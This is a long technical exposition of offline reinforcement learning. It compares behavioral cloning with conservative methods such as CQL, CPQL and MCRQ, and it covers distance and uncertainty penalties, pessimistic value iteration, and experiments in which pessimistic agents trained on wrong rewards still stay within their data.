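If caution keeps a policy near the data, simply copying the data might work as well. By 2021 several research groups had reported that this approach, behavioral cloning, matched or outperformed offline reinforcement learning, while others had found the opposite. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) investigates the conditions under which each method does better.

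Their theory covers sparse-reward tasks, in which the agent succeeds or fails once per episode and the total reward is at most 1. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective length of the task, S the number of states and N the number of recorded transitions. Let C be the coverage ratio for the best policy, which equals 1 when the data come from a perfect expert. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

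- for cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N
- for a conservative method: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

With 100 states, an effective length of 100, a million transitions and a perfect expert, the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for the conservative method. If the expert is very slightly imperfect, with C = 1.01, the conservative bound stays at 0.11 and the cloning bound rises to 0.51. More data would shrink the conservative bound towards zero, but the cloning bound would fall only to 0.5, because cloning still copies the expert's mistakes.

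With a perfect expert, no method can do better than cloning in the worst case, because any learner can then fail only in states that are missing from the data, where rewards don't help either. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning, even with good demonstrations, if the starting conditions change between recording and use or if the task has few critical states, where only a few actions will work. A robot reaching for an object can approach in many ways and needs precision only for the grasp. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from the rewards that most approaches are fine, whereas cloning uses its data to imitate the exact approach. Walking along a cliff edge is the opposite case, since every step is critical.

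Noisy data can even help. If an expert sometimes strays and recovers, the data include both the mistakes and how to recover from them. Under a condition on how well the data cover the best policy, a conservative method's shortfall grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning on expert data grows in proportion to the length.

These results concern a method that subtracts a penalty based on how often each state-action pair occurs in the data, but the large experiments used CQL as the representative offline method. The test tasks were robot manipulation, AntMaze, the robot hand and seven Atari games, all with sparse rewards. For the noisy versions, Kumar and colleagues used failed attempts by a noisy expert or, for Atari, data from earlier in an agent's training, and kept the amount of data equal. They gave cloning an unfair advantage by reporting its best result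 from any point in training. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33 | 23 | 52 | 92 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15 | 12 | 24 | 86 |
| Medium maze | 53 | 21 | 56 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55 | 19 | 67 | – |
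| Large maze | 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1 | 0 | 5 | – |

The manipulation tasks support the argument about noise. CQL trained on data that included a noisy expert's failures succeeded about nine times in ten, while cloning trained on the same amount of flawless data succeeded at most one time in three. The gap was larger on the 80-step task than on the 40-step one. On Atari, where an episode can last 27,000 steps, CQL with noisy data did much better than cloning an expert. It also clearly beat a method that estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it only once, even though that method was tuned in the real games.

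CQL compares much less favorably with cloning on clean expert data. Untuned CQL beat cloning on only one of 11 tasks (the seven in the table and four with the robot hand), by less than the margin of error. Tuning put it ahead on eight, several of them by small margins. Varied starting positions helped in the medium maze, as the theory predicts. In the large maze, the lead of 5 to 1 is smaller than the variation between runs.

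A conservative method is worth using when the recorded actions include mistakes and the rewards can be used to identify them. In such data, a good action may be rare, and CQL penalizes rare actions most heavily.

### Ways to loosen the penalty

Zhang and colleagues changed the objective by multiplying its push-up term by 1 + δ, where δ is the smaller of the divergence in that state and a tolerance Δ. The average penalty is then α times the difference between the divergence and δ, so the policy is penalised only for divergence above Δ. In the two-action problem with Δ = 1, the policy can take B up to 40 per cent of the time without penalty. It stops at that limit, and the expected reward rises to 1.2.

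They also grouped similar transitions and trained more often on those from small groups, so that rare expert data would carry more weight. They report better scores than earlier methods on most D4RL tasks and on their own mixtures. However, the looser rule applies no penalty inside the tolerance to offset sampling error, so a lucky record can again produce an overestimate.

Kim and Oh leave the penalty as it is and change the Bellman target, so that a weaker penalty is enough. Their method, conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, revives an online technique from 1994. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then relies on an estimate for the learned policy's next action. CPQL uses several recorded steps in a row:

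target = r + γ × [(1 − λ) × (estimated value of the learned policy's action in the next state) + λ × (the same target, computed for the next recorded step)]

With λ = 0 this is CQL's usual target. As λ approaches 1, the target depends more on recorded rewards and less on estimates for actions that the data may not contain. Kim and Oh use stretches of five steps. In the exact case, the estimates converge to the value of a policy that follows the data with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. There is less overestimation to correct, so α can be smaller.

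On D4RL, averaged over five seeds, CPQL scored a total of 1,252 on the 15 locomotion datasets, against 1,010 for CQL. It scored 398 against 304 on the six AntMaze tasks, and 167 against 94 on eight robot-hand tasks. On Hopper with data from a half-trained policy, the score rose from 53 with CQL to 100 with CPQL. Much of the improvement was already available from other ways of loosening CQL, since two earlier methods in the same comparison, MCQ and EPQ, reached about 1,190 on locomotion. On one of the small mazes, CPQL scored 69 against CQL's 84. Its guarantee of doing at least as well as the behaviour policy holds for the blended policy, and Kim and Oh concede that using several recorded steps can hurt when the recorded behaviour is poor.

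*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) starts instead from TD3+BC, which already pulls the policy towards recorded actions. Its method, MCRQ, also subtracts from the Bellman target a term proportional to the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A correction then draws the target towards the network's current estimate, from above or below. The estimate for an unfamiliar action therefore drops according to its distance from a recorded action, and the method does not push down the value of every action missing from the data.

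Chen and Chen compared 12 methods on the 15 locomotion datasets. MCRQ had the best score, or shared it, on eight of them and beat CQL on 13. One MCRQ training run took 14 hours, compared with 34 for CQL. On Hopper with data from an agent's training history, MCRQ scored lower than CQL and two other methods.

### Why the strength is hard to set

The lower-bound theorem gives a value of α that is large enough, but nobody can compute it for a real problem. The formula contains a constant for how noisy the environment is, the number of visits to the least-visited state, and the divergence of a policy that the agent hasn't learned yet. This α must also be large enough for the worst state, so it would generally be too cautious everywhere else.

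The right α also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the two-action problem were ten times larger, the policy with α = 0.5 would take B 55 per cent of the time instead of 14.5, although the problem is the same.

A small change in α can reverse the result. The Atari version of CQL uses the soft maximum in its penalty and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the two-action problem, that agent always takes B at α = 0.11 and earns 1.5. At α = 0.12 it always takes A and earns 1.0, which is less than the recorded behaviour earned. Real tasks have many states, so the switch won't be as abrupt, but Kim and Oh found that CQL's scores on Walker2d were very sensitive to α across values from 0.1 to 5. CPQL's scores varied less, which may matter more in practice than its higher peak score.

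In their 2020 Atari experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to 1 with 10 per cent of the data, 4 with 1 per cent, and 0.5 with the first 20 per cent of an agent's experience. In the robot experiments, the algorithm adjusted α itself, raising it when the push-down average exceeded the push-up average by more than a budget τ and otherwise lowering it towards zero. This worked better than a fixed α, and far better in the mazes, but someone still has to choose τ. Kumar and colleagues used 10 for locomotion and 5 for the kitchen and the robot hand.

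A programmer can test an image classifier on held-back labelled pictures, but held-back transitions in offline learning show only what followed the recorded actions, and choosing α requires knowing how a different policy would do. The learned values can't guide the choice, because α changes them. In the two-action problem, the estimated value of the learned policy is 1.06 at α = 0.5, 1.11 at α = 0.1 and 1.28 at α = 0.025. Choosing the setting with the highest estimate would always favour the least caution. That happens to be right in this problem, but in the Hopper experiment it would have picked the setting with runaway estimates.

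Researchers can usually avoid this problem because their tasks are simulations. Chen and Chen ran each policy in the simulator every 5,000 training steps, and they list separate values of MCRQ's three settings for each of the 15 datasets. The best values differ even for the same robot. As they gave estimated value more weight relative to copying, scores mostly rose on HalfCheetah data from a half-trained policy, but performance collapsed on HalfCheetah expert data. A hospital with a fixed set of records could not run these trials on its patients, so it would not know whether the same change would help or hurt.

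In their comparison with cloning, Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running the policy, by checking the learned values. Extremely negative values suggested that the network was memorising its data, so they randomly switched off parts of it during training. Stable values suggested that it could use more capacity, and they trained it accordingly. This tuning raised CQL's result in the medium maze from 21 to 56 per cent. They add that the procedure doesn't solve every tuning problem, and in the large maze, with expert data, tuned CQL still never reached the goal.

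## Penalties for distance and penalties for uncertainty: theory and gridworld tests

CQL's penalty depends on how unusual an action is in the data, which is different from how little is known about it. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) distinguish penalties based on each and work out what each kind can guarantee. They first explain why choosing the option with the highest estimate goes wrong.

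### The regret bound

Suppose a method gives every policy π an estimated value V̂(π) and picks the policy with the highest estimate, π̂. Write V(π) for the true value and π* for the truly best policy. The regret is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one, V(π*) − V(π̂). For any policy π whatsoever, the regret equals

[V(π*) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate, so dropping it can only make the total larger. The last bracket is the overestimate for the chosen policy, which can't exceed the largest overestimate for any policy. All this holds for every π, so one can use whichever π makes the first bracket smallest. The result is

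regret ≤ min over π of { [V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] } + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)]

The minimum is small as long as one good policy has an estimate that isn't much too low, even if every other policy is underestimated. The maximum is small only if no policy has an estimate that is much too high, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice of policy. Buckman and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are equal in some cases.

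Their example has one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 in 99 per cent of tries, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. Each of the others does so in 1 per cent of tries, and the dataset contains one try of each. About ten of those single tries will have given a reward of 1, so those actions have an average of 1, while the first action averages about 0.99. An agent that trusts the averages almost always picks one of those ten and gets an expected reward of 0.01. In the bound, the minimum is close to zero, because the first action is excellent and its estimate is accurate. The maximum is 0.99, and the actual regret is 0.98. The example involves no neural network, so this failure can happen without the bad extrapolation that ruined the Hopper agents.

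Pessimism trades one kind of error for the other by lowering estimates, which shrinks the maximum but may raise the minimum. This is a good trade because the maximum runs over every policy. The lowering has to be selective, though, because subtracting 5 from every estimate takes 5 off the maximum, adds 5 to the minimum and leaves the choice of policy unchanged.

### Two penalties

An uncertainty penalty lowers the value of a state-action pair according to how far off its estimate could be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the dataset contains a pair n times, a standard statistical inequality gives the penalty

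α/(1 − γ) × the smaller of 1 and √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

M is the number of state-action pairs, δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds this limit for at least one pair, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 actions (γ = 0, α = 1, δ = 0.05), the penalty is 0.023 for the first action and 1 for each of the others. The first action keeps a value of about 0.97, the actions that looked good by luck fall to 0, and the agent correctly chooses the first action.

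A distance penalty lowers the value of a policy according to how far it departs from the recorded behaviour. In each state it is

α/(1 − γ)² × D

where D is half the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the policy's probability and the recorded frequency. D is 0 for a copy of the recorded behaviour and 1 for a policy that shares no actions with it. Buckman and colleagues put BCQ, BEAR and CQL in this family, since each in its own way holds the policy near the data.

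A distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every departure from the recorded behaviour as equally and completely unknown. Even with no data on a state-action pair, the error in its one-step estimate is at most 1/(1 − γ), because no value is larger than that. Substituting this maximum for the real uncertainty of every pair, and bounding how much uncertainty a policy can add by leaving the recorded behaviour, gives exactly the distance penalty. The formula no longer contains n, so the penalty can't shrink as data accumulate.

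Both kinds of penalty can be applied to the two-action problem, where action A gives a reward of 1.0 and makes up 90 per cent of the data, and action B gives 1.5 and makes up the rest. Take an uncertainty penalty of 1/√n and suppose the recorded averages happen to be right. With ten records, B scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and A scores 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so the agent takes A. With 20 records, B scores 0.79 and A scores 0.76, and from then on the agent takes B. Under a distance penalty of αD, each unit of probability moved from A to B adds 0.5 to the expected reward and α to the penalty. If α is above 0.5, the agent keeps taking B only 10 per cent of the time, however many records it has.

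For the uncertainty penalty, the regret bound becomes

regret ≤ min over π of { [V(π*) − V(π)] + (1 + α) U(π) } + (1 − α) × (max over π of U(π))

where U(π) is the uncertainty that policy π accumulates along its way. Suppose the best policy has U = 2 and the least understood policy has U = 50. Without a penalty the bound is 52, and with α = 1 it is 4. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best α to lie between the extremes, presumably because U is a worst-case figure and usually overstates the real error.

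The bound also explains why random records, which worsen cloning, do little harm to the uncertainty-penalised agent: they don't reduce the information that a few expert records provide.

### When a distance penalty becomes imitation

According to Buckman and colleagues, an agent with the distance penalty only imitates once α reaches 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.01, near the bottom of a scale that runs to 1.

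The threshold can be checked by starting from a policy that copies the recorded behaviour, which has zero penalty and values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Moving a tenth of the probability in one state from one action to another gains at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, when the old action is worth 0 and the new one 100. It also raises D by 0.1, which adds a penalty of α × 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000α. When α = 0.01 this penalty is 10, so no change in a single state improves the policy. No combination of changes does either, because a policy that no single-state change improves is already the best one under the penalised values. In general, the penalty per unit of probability moved is α/(1 − γ)² and the gain is at most 1/(1 − γ), so imitation is optimal whenever α ≥ 1 − γ.

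The theory guarantees that the overestimates are gone only at α = 1, a hundred times the value at which learning stops, so any useful setting is far lower and gives only partial protection. Buckman and colleagues derive the exact policy such an agent follows. In each state, any action whose estimate is more than α/(1 − γ)² below the highest loses all its probability to the action with the highest estimate, and the rest keep their recorded frequencies. At α = 0.001 this margin is 10. But the action with the highest estimate may never appear in the dataset, because D measures how much probability moves and not where it goes. An untried action whose estimate is inflated by more than the margin can still take probability from recorded actions, which couldn't happen in the tabular form of batch-constrained Q-learning.

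### The gridworld and MinAtar experiments

The gridworld has 64 squares and four moves. A fifth of the time, the agent moves in a random direction. Each move in each square has its own probability of giving a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Buckman and colleagues compared four methods: cloning, a method with no penalty, a method with a distance penalty, and a method with an uncertainty penalty. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials. In one experiment, the dataset held 2,000 transitions, while the policy that collected them ranged from fully random to optimal. In the other, the data came from an optimal policy that acted at random half the time, and the dataset ranged from 1 to 200,000 transitions.

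The results matched the theory in outline.

- Cloning did well only when the policy that collected the data did well.
- The plain method did badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy, since many pairs were missing, and better as the data became more random or more plentiful.
- The distance penalty roughly followed cloning and improved on it somewhat, but did not approach the optimum as the data grew.
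- The uncertainty penalty approached the optimum and did best overall.

The penalties in these runs were much weaker than the ones in the theorems. Buckman and colleagues combined all the constants into α and set it to 1 for both methods after a manual search. For the distance penalty, the whole multiplier on D was therefore 1, compared with 10,000 in the full-strength version and 100 at the imitation threshold. As with CQL, tuning α requires trials in the environment, so the comparison shows how the two penalties behave when such trials are possible.

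The deep-learning test used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. A deep Q-learning agent first learned each game, then generated 500,000 transitions with varying amounts of randomness. They tested only the distance penalty, with a multiplier of 0.25, because they knew of no sound way to compute uncertainty for a neural network. The plain method did well on highly random data and badly on data from the trained agent, while cloning improved as the data came closer to the trained agent's own play. The penalised method copied the trained agent when the data came from it, and improved somewhat on the behaviour in more varied data.

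Freeway was the exception. At intermediate levels of randomness, the plain method played almost perfectly, while the penalised method barely improved on cloning. The data must therefore have been sufficient for learning to play well, and since the penalty was the only relevant difference between the methods, it probably held the agent back. The hyperparameters may also have contributed, since they were tuned only on another game, Breakout, and the same setting was used throughout. With three trials per condition, the MinAtar results are also much less certain than the gridworld ones.

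### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) turned the uncertainty penalty into an algorithm with a sharper guarantee, called pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H, with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each state-action pair and subtracting the uncertainty penalty.

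1. It estimates the value from the recorded rewards and the values it has already computed for the next step.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ.
3. It cuts the result off at zero from below, and from above at the largest reward still obtainable.

In each state it then takes the action with the highest result and passes that value back to the previous step. In a small finite problem the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β / √(n(s, a) + 1)

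where n(s, a) is the number of times the dataset contains the pair at that step. Algorithms that explore online often add this same quantity as a bonus, to draw the agent towards pairs it has seldom tried. Changing the sign turns curiosity into caution.

Jin and colleagues explain the need for the penalty by what they call spurious correlation. The learner picks its policy because the estimate is high, and an estimate is often high because the data happened to be lucky. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the penalised estimate of the chosen policy can't be too high, and this source of regret disappears. What remains is

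regret ≤ 2 × (the sum of Γ along the path of the best policy)

Pairs off that path don't appear in the bound. Take a ten-step task with fixed outcomes, where the dataset contains each of the ten pairs on the best path 99 times. Each penalty is β/10 and the bound is 2β. With 9,999 records of each pair, the bound falls to 0.2β. These values are the same even if the demonstrators spent nearly all their time on some terrible action elsewhere or never visited most of the states. The learned policy can therefore do much better than the people or programs that made the data, as long as the dataset has enough records of the best path, even if those are a small share of the total.

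The theorem's β grows with the length of the task and the number of pairs, so the bound is usually too loose to be numerically useful for a real problem. But Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors of that same kind. Yin and colleagues describe a refinement that replaces the count-based penalty, of order H/√n, with one that depends on how variable the outcomes are. If the outcomes are certain, the penalty shrinks to order H/n. For H = 10 and n = 100 records, that is 0.1 instead of 1.

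Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, nobody can check whether the data cover it. The guarantee weakens gradually as coverage worsens. Under the general bound from Buckman and colleagues with α = 1, regret is at most any policy's own shortfall plus twice its uncertainty, so a pessimistic agent at least competes with the best policy that the data cover well. This helps little if the data cover no good policy. Steier advises estimating coverage before deploying a learned policy and, where it is poor, collecting more data instead of deploying.

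### Is pessimism needed?

The case for pessimism depends partly on the data. According to Yin and colleagues, if every reachable state-action pair has a reasonable probability in the data, using the estimates without a penalty achieves the best possible worst-case rate. Pessimism is useful when the data cover one good policy and little else.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, go further and question whether pessimism is special at all. They study the simplest case, a single choice among k actions, where the dataset contains action i some number of times nᵢ. A rule scores each action as

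average recorded reward + α/√nᵢ

and takes the highest score. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so that it favours what it knows least about. They prove that in the worst case every rule has a regret of at least the order of 1/√n for the least-tried action. They also prove that all of these rules achieve this, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. By the usual standard of worst-case performance, pessimism, neutrality and optimism come out equal.

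The reason is that the worst case includes both overestimating and underestimating a rarely tried action. In the 1,000-action example, suppose the first action pays out half the time and the other 999 pay out 99 per cent of the time. The pessimistic agent picks the first action, because its value is well estimated and the others have been tried only once each, and earns 0.5 on average. The neutral agent picks any action that paid out and earns 0.99. With only one record of the least-tried action, the worst-case guarantee is too weak to show that either agent does badly in either version of the problem.

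Xiao and colleagues then tried a finer standard, which compares each rule with the rule best suited to the particular problem, and showed that no rule can meet it. They used two problems with two actions each, identical except that the better action is swapped. A rule that leans towards the first action does very well in one problem and badly in the other, while a neutral rule does worse in each problem than a rule that leans the right way. The gap, measured as a ratio, grows without limit as the data increase. This contrasts with online learning, where an agent can find out which problem it is in.

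Pessimism regains its advantage when regret is divided by the difficulty of the problem, meaning how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. By this measure the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be worse by any amount. In the original example, the best action has 10,000 records, so the problem is easy and the neutral agent's regret of 0.98 counts heavily. In the reversed example, each of the best actions has a single record, so the problem is hard and the pessimistic agent's reward of 0.5 counts little against it.

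Whether to accept that standard depends on which failures matter. It penalises an agent for choosing an action that looked good only by chance, but not for missing an opportunity that barely appeared in the data. Someone who wants to learn a safe policy from the records of competent people will probably accept it. There is no reason to accept it when the data is a log of failed attempts and the good option is the one nobody tried.

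Buckman and colleagues also make a more empirical argument, that in most real tasks good policies are rare and bad ones are common, so a policy with an inflated estimate is probably bad. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting. Suppose that a dataset contains five of ten actions many times and the other five once each, with the split decided by chance. The optimistic rule can have the better guarantee only when the well-recorded actions are exactly the five worst, which happens once in 252 draws. With two actions it happens half the time. In their simulations, the pessimistic rule did better on a share of random problems that approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew. A sequence of decisions offers an enormous number of policies, so this favours pessimism in practice, provided that the dataset isn't systematically made up of bad choices.

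Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, studied a learner that chooses actions but sees only the rewards earned by another party. A standard method divides each observed reward by the probability that the other party took that action, which makes the estimates right on average. They add a small constant to that probability before dividing. A constant of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 2 per cent for an action the other party takes half the time, and by 50 per cent for one it takes 1 per cent of the time. With this mild pessimism, the learner's guarantee against any given policy depends on how well the observations cover that policy. Without it, the standard analysis gives a guarantee that depends on the least-observed action. They say their results don't settle whether pessimism is the best approach, but it does give this kind of guarantee.

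### Uncertainty in neural networks by 2026

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues advised researchers to stop working on distance penalties. They expected better uncertainty estimates for neural networks to bring dramatic improvements and make distance penalties obsolete. Such estimates were hard to obtain because training a network on one state changes its estimates for others, so visit counts no longer measure its uncertainty.

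That forecast has not come true so far. *Flow Q-Learning* and other recent methods still hold the policy close to the recorded actions. The usual measure of uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately initialised value networks. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) reports that ensembles can work well but take a lot of computation and lack strong theoretical guarantees, and that the size of the penalty may have to be set ad hoc. Theory has made some progress. *VIPeR* (2023) gives guarantees for neural networks with a method that gets its pessimism from randomisation instead of an explicit margin of error. On linear test problems built to be hard, a greedy method without pessimism failed to learn. A linear version of VIPeR matched a method with explicit margins once there were about 400 recorded episodes, and did worse with fewer.

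Valdettaro and colleagues avoid the measurement. They give the learner a prior belief that every action is poor, update it with the data, and have the agent maximise the updated average. In a single decision, suppose the prior belief for an action's value is centred on −10 with a variance of 100, and each recorded reward has a noise variance of 1. With no records, the estimate stays at −10. One record of a reward of 1 moves it to 0.89, and a hundred such records move it to 0.999. The pessimism fades as the data grow, as an uncertainty penalty does, although the agent does not use its uncertainty when choosing.

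With a suitable prior, every state-action pair whose value is determined by the data provably ranks above every pair whose value isn't. The proof covers finite problems with deterministic outcomes and, unlike the theorem for batch-constrained Q-learning, doesn't require a coherent dataset. The deep version adds one term to the training objective of a standard algorithm, and it beat comparable methods on the D4RL locomotion tasks. The comparison left out ensemble-based methods because they need much more computation, so it doesn't show how the prior would fare against the uncertainty estimates it is meant to replace.

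## Training on wrong rewards: how pessimism keeps an agent inside its data

The agents in the previous sections all learned from correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic agents on wrong rewards. The agents often did well anyway, in some cases with rewards that were the exact opposite of the true ones. So pessimism not only corrects bad estimates but also holds an agent to the kind of behaviour in the data. If that behaviour is mostly sensible, the agent can do well with no usable information about the task.

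### The experiment

Li and colleagues took standard offline datasets and replaced the rewards in three ways. The "zero" version gives every transition a reward of 0, the "random" version draws each reward evenly between 0 and 1, and the "negated" version flips the sign of the true reward. They trained five algorithms on each version:

- ATAC and PSPI, which have theoretical guarantees and judge a policy by value estimates about as low as the data allow
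- CQL and IQL, which are popular in practice
- the decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent history and a target return, and has no built-in pessimism

With the tuning runs, this came to about 16,000 agents.

The main tests used D4RL data for three robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with five datasets each. The "random" data come from an untrained policy, the "medium" data from a half-trained one, and the "expert" data from a fully trained one. The "medium-replay" data are what an agent stored while training to the medium level, and the "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert behaviour. The table gives the average score of the recorded behaviour, the score of a cloned policy, and ATAC's scores with each kind of reward. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

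| Dataset | Recorded | Cloned | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
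| Walker2d random | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
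| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The most striking result came from the medium Hopper data. The true reward adds 1 for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating this reward therefore encourages falling over or hopping backwards. The agent trained on the negated reward scored 91.5, about twice the average of the recorded behaviour. It stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the recorded episodes.

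The wrong-reward agents benefited slightly from the true reward. For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. They then trained ten fresh agents with that setting, which guards against lucky runs but doesn't remove this benefit.

### A grid with lava and a key

In a small example of this, an agent moves around a grid where touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives −1. Recordings that touch the lava stop there, and the others run until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, even past the limit. Li and colleagues trained pessimistic value iteration, which lowers the value of rarely recorded actions, on this data with each of the wrong rewards. It learned the same policy all three times and went to the key. Cloning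 failed because it copies all the recorded steps, including those that led to bad endings.

As an invented example, suppose the agent plans 20 steps ahead, the time limit is 10 steps, and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step beyond the end of a recording. One route touches the lava on step 3, another wanders until the time limit, and a third reaches the key on step 6 and stays there. The estimated totals, without the smaller penalties for rare actions, are as follows.

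| Route | True reward | Zero | Random (on average) | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava | −18 | −17 | −15.5 | −16 |
| Wanders | −10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Reaches the key | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The key has the highest total in every column. Even with the negated reward, where touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and touching the key gives −1, the 17 unrecorded steps after the lava far outweigh the difference. The agent avoids the lava because the recordings stop there, and they stop there because whoever collected the data ended an episode when something went wrong.

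Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for an agent's tendency to stay inside the data for a long time. Low value estimates for whatever is missing from the data are enough to produce this tendency, even without a reward for staying alive.

### The implicit constraint

The theory behind this says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained Markov decision process that nobody wrote down. Let r be whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the pair lies outside the support of the data and 0 if it lies inside. The problem is to

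maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ 0

This is a hard constraint, so the agent must never leave the support of the data, and the reward only ranks the policies that stay within it. Constraint inference can also lead to this prohibition, by marking everything the demonstrators didn't do as forbidden.

The proof uses a property that Li and colleagues call admissibility. An algorithm is admissible to degree R if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the data on supported state-action pairs and takes any values between −R and 1 on unsupported ones. More pessimistic algorithms have a larger R.

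A rough version of the argument uses the harshest of these reward functions, which penalizes each unsupported step by R. A policy that stays inside the data never incurs this penalty. If recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, total returns from supported steps lie between −100 and 100, so a policy can gain at most 200 by leaving the data. If the learned policy takes x unsupported steps on average (counting later ones for less), its total penalty averages Rx. For it to do about as well as a policy that stays inside the data, Rx can be at most about 200, so with R = 20,000, x can be at most about 0.01.

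Li and colleagues prove admissibility for ATAC, PSPI, pessimistic value iteration with a discount factor, and several algorithms that learn a model of the environment, but not for CQL or IQL. The proofs also assume that the data cover the best policy, and they don't account for the difficulty of finding a good policy with a neural network.

The constraint covers the whole future, so it is stronger than a rule to take a recorded action at every step. When recordings end early, that rule can lead the agent to a state with no recorded actions, which is why the theorem for batch-constrained Q-learning requires a coherent dataset. A pessimistic agent can handle recordings that end early because it assigns a low value to such a state and passes that value back to the steps that lead there.

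### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data is useful only if the policies that stay inside are good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. They define it by solving the constrained problem above with each reward in a given set of possible wrong rewards, then measuring how far the worst solution falls short of the best possible return under the true reward. If the shortfall is at most ε, the data are 1/ε-positively biased. If it is zero, the bias is infinite, and solving the problem with any reward in the set gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

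Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, since an agent can stay inside the data only by repeating that policy. This explains why the reward hardly matters in the expert rows of the table. No expert produced the recordings in the lava example, but the longer ones are closer to the best behaviour, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. Good demonstrators don't guarantee a positive bias. If an expert takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps, a cloned policy will be nearly as good as the expert, but the terrible action is inside the support, so an agent with the wrong reward may take it every time.

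To estimate the bias in practice, one trains the same algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards, takes the lowest of the three true returns, and computes

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − lowest return, 0)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If one uses the scores in the table and sets J* to 100, the medium Hopper data get 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. The medium-expert HalfCheetah data get 1.7, and the expert Hopper data get infinity, because even the lowest score is above 100. The estimate requires running the policies and scoring them by the true reward, so it can describe a benchmark but can't warn a hospital about its own records.

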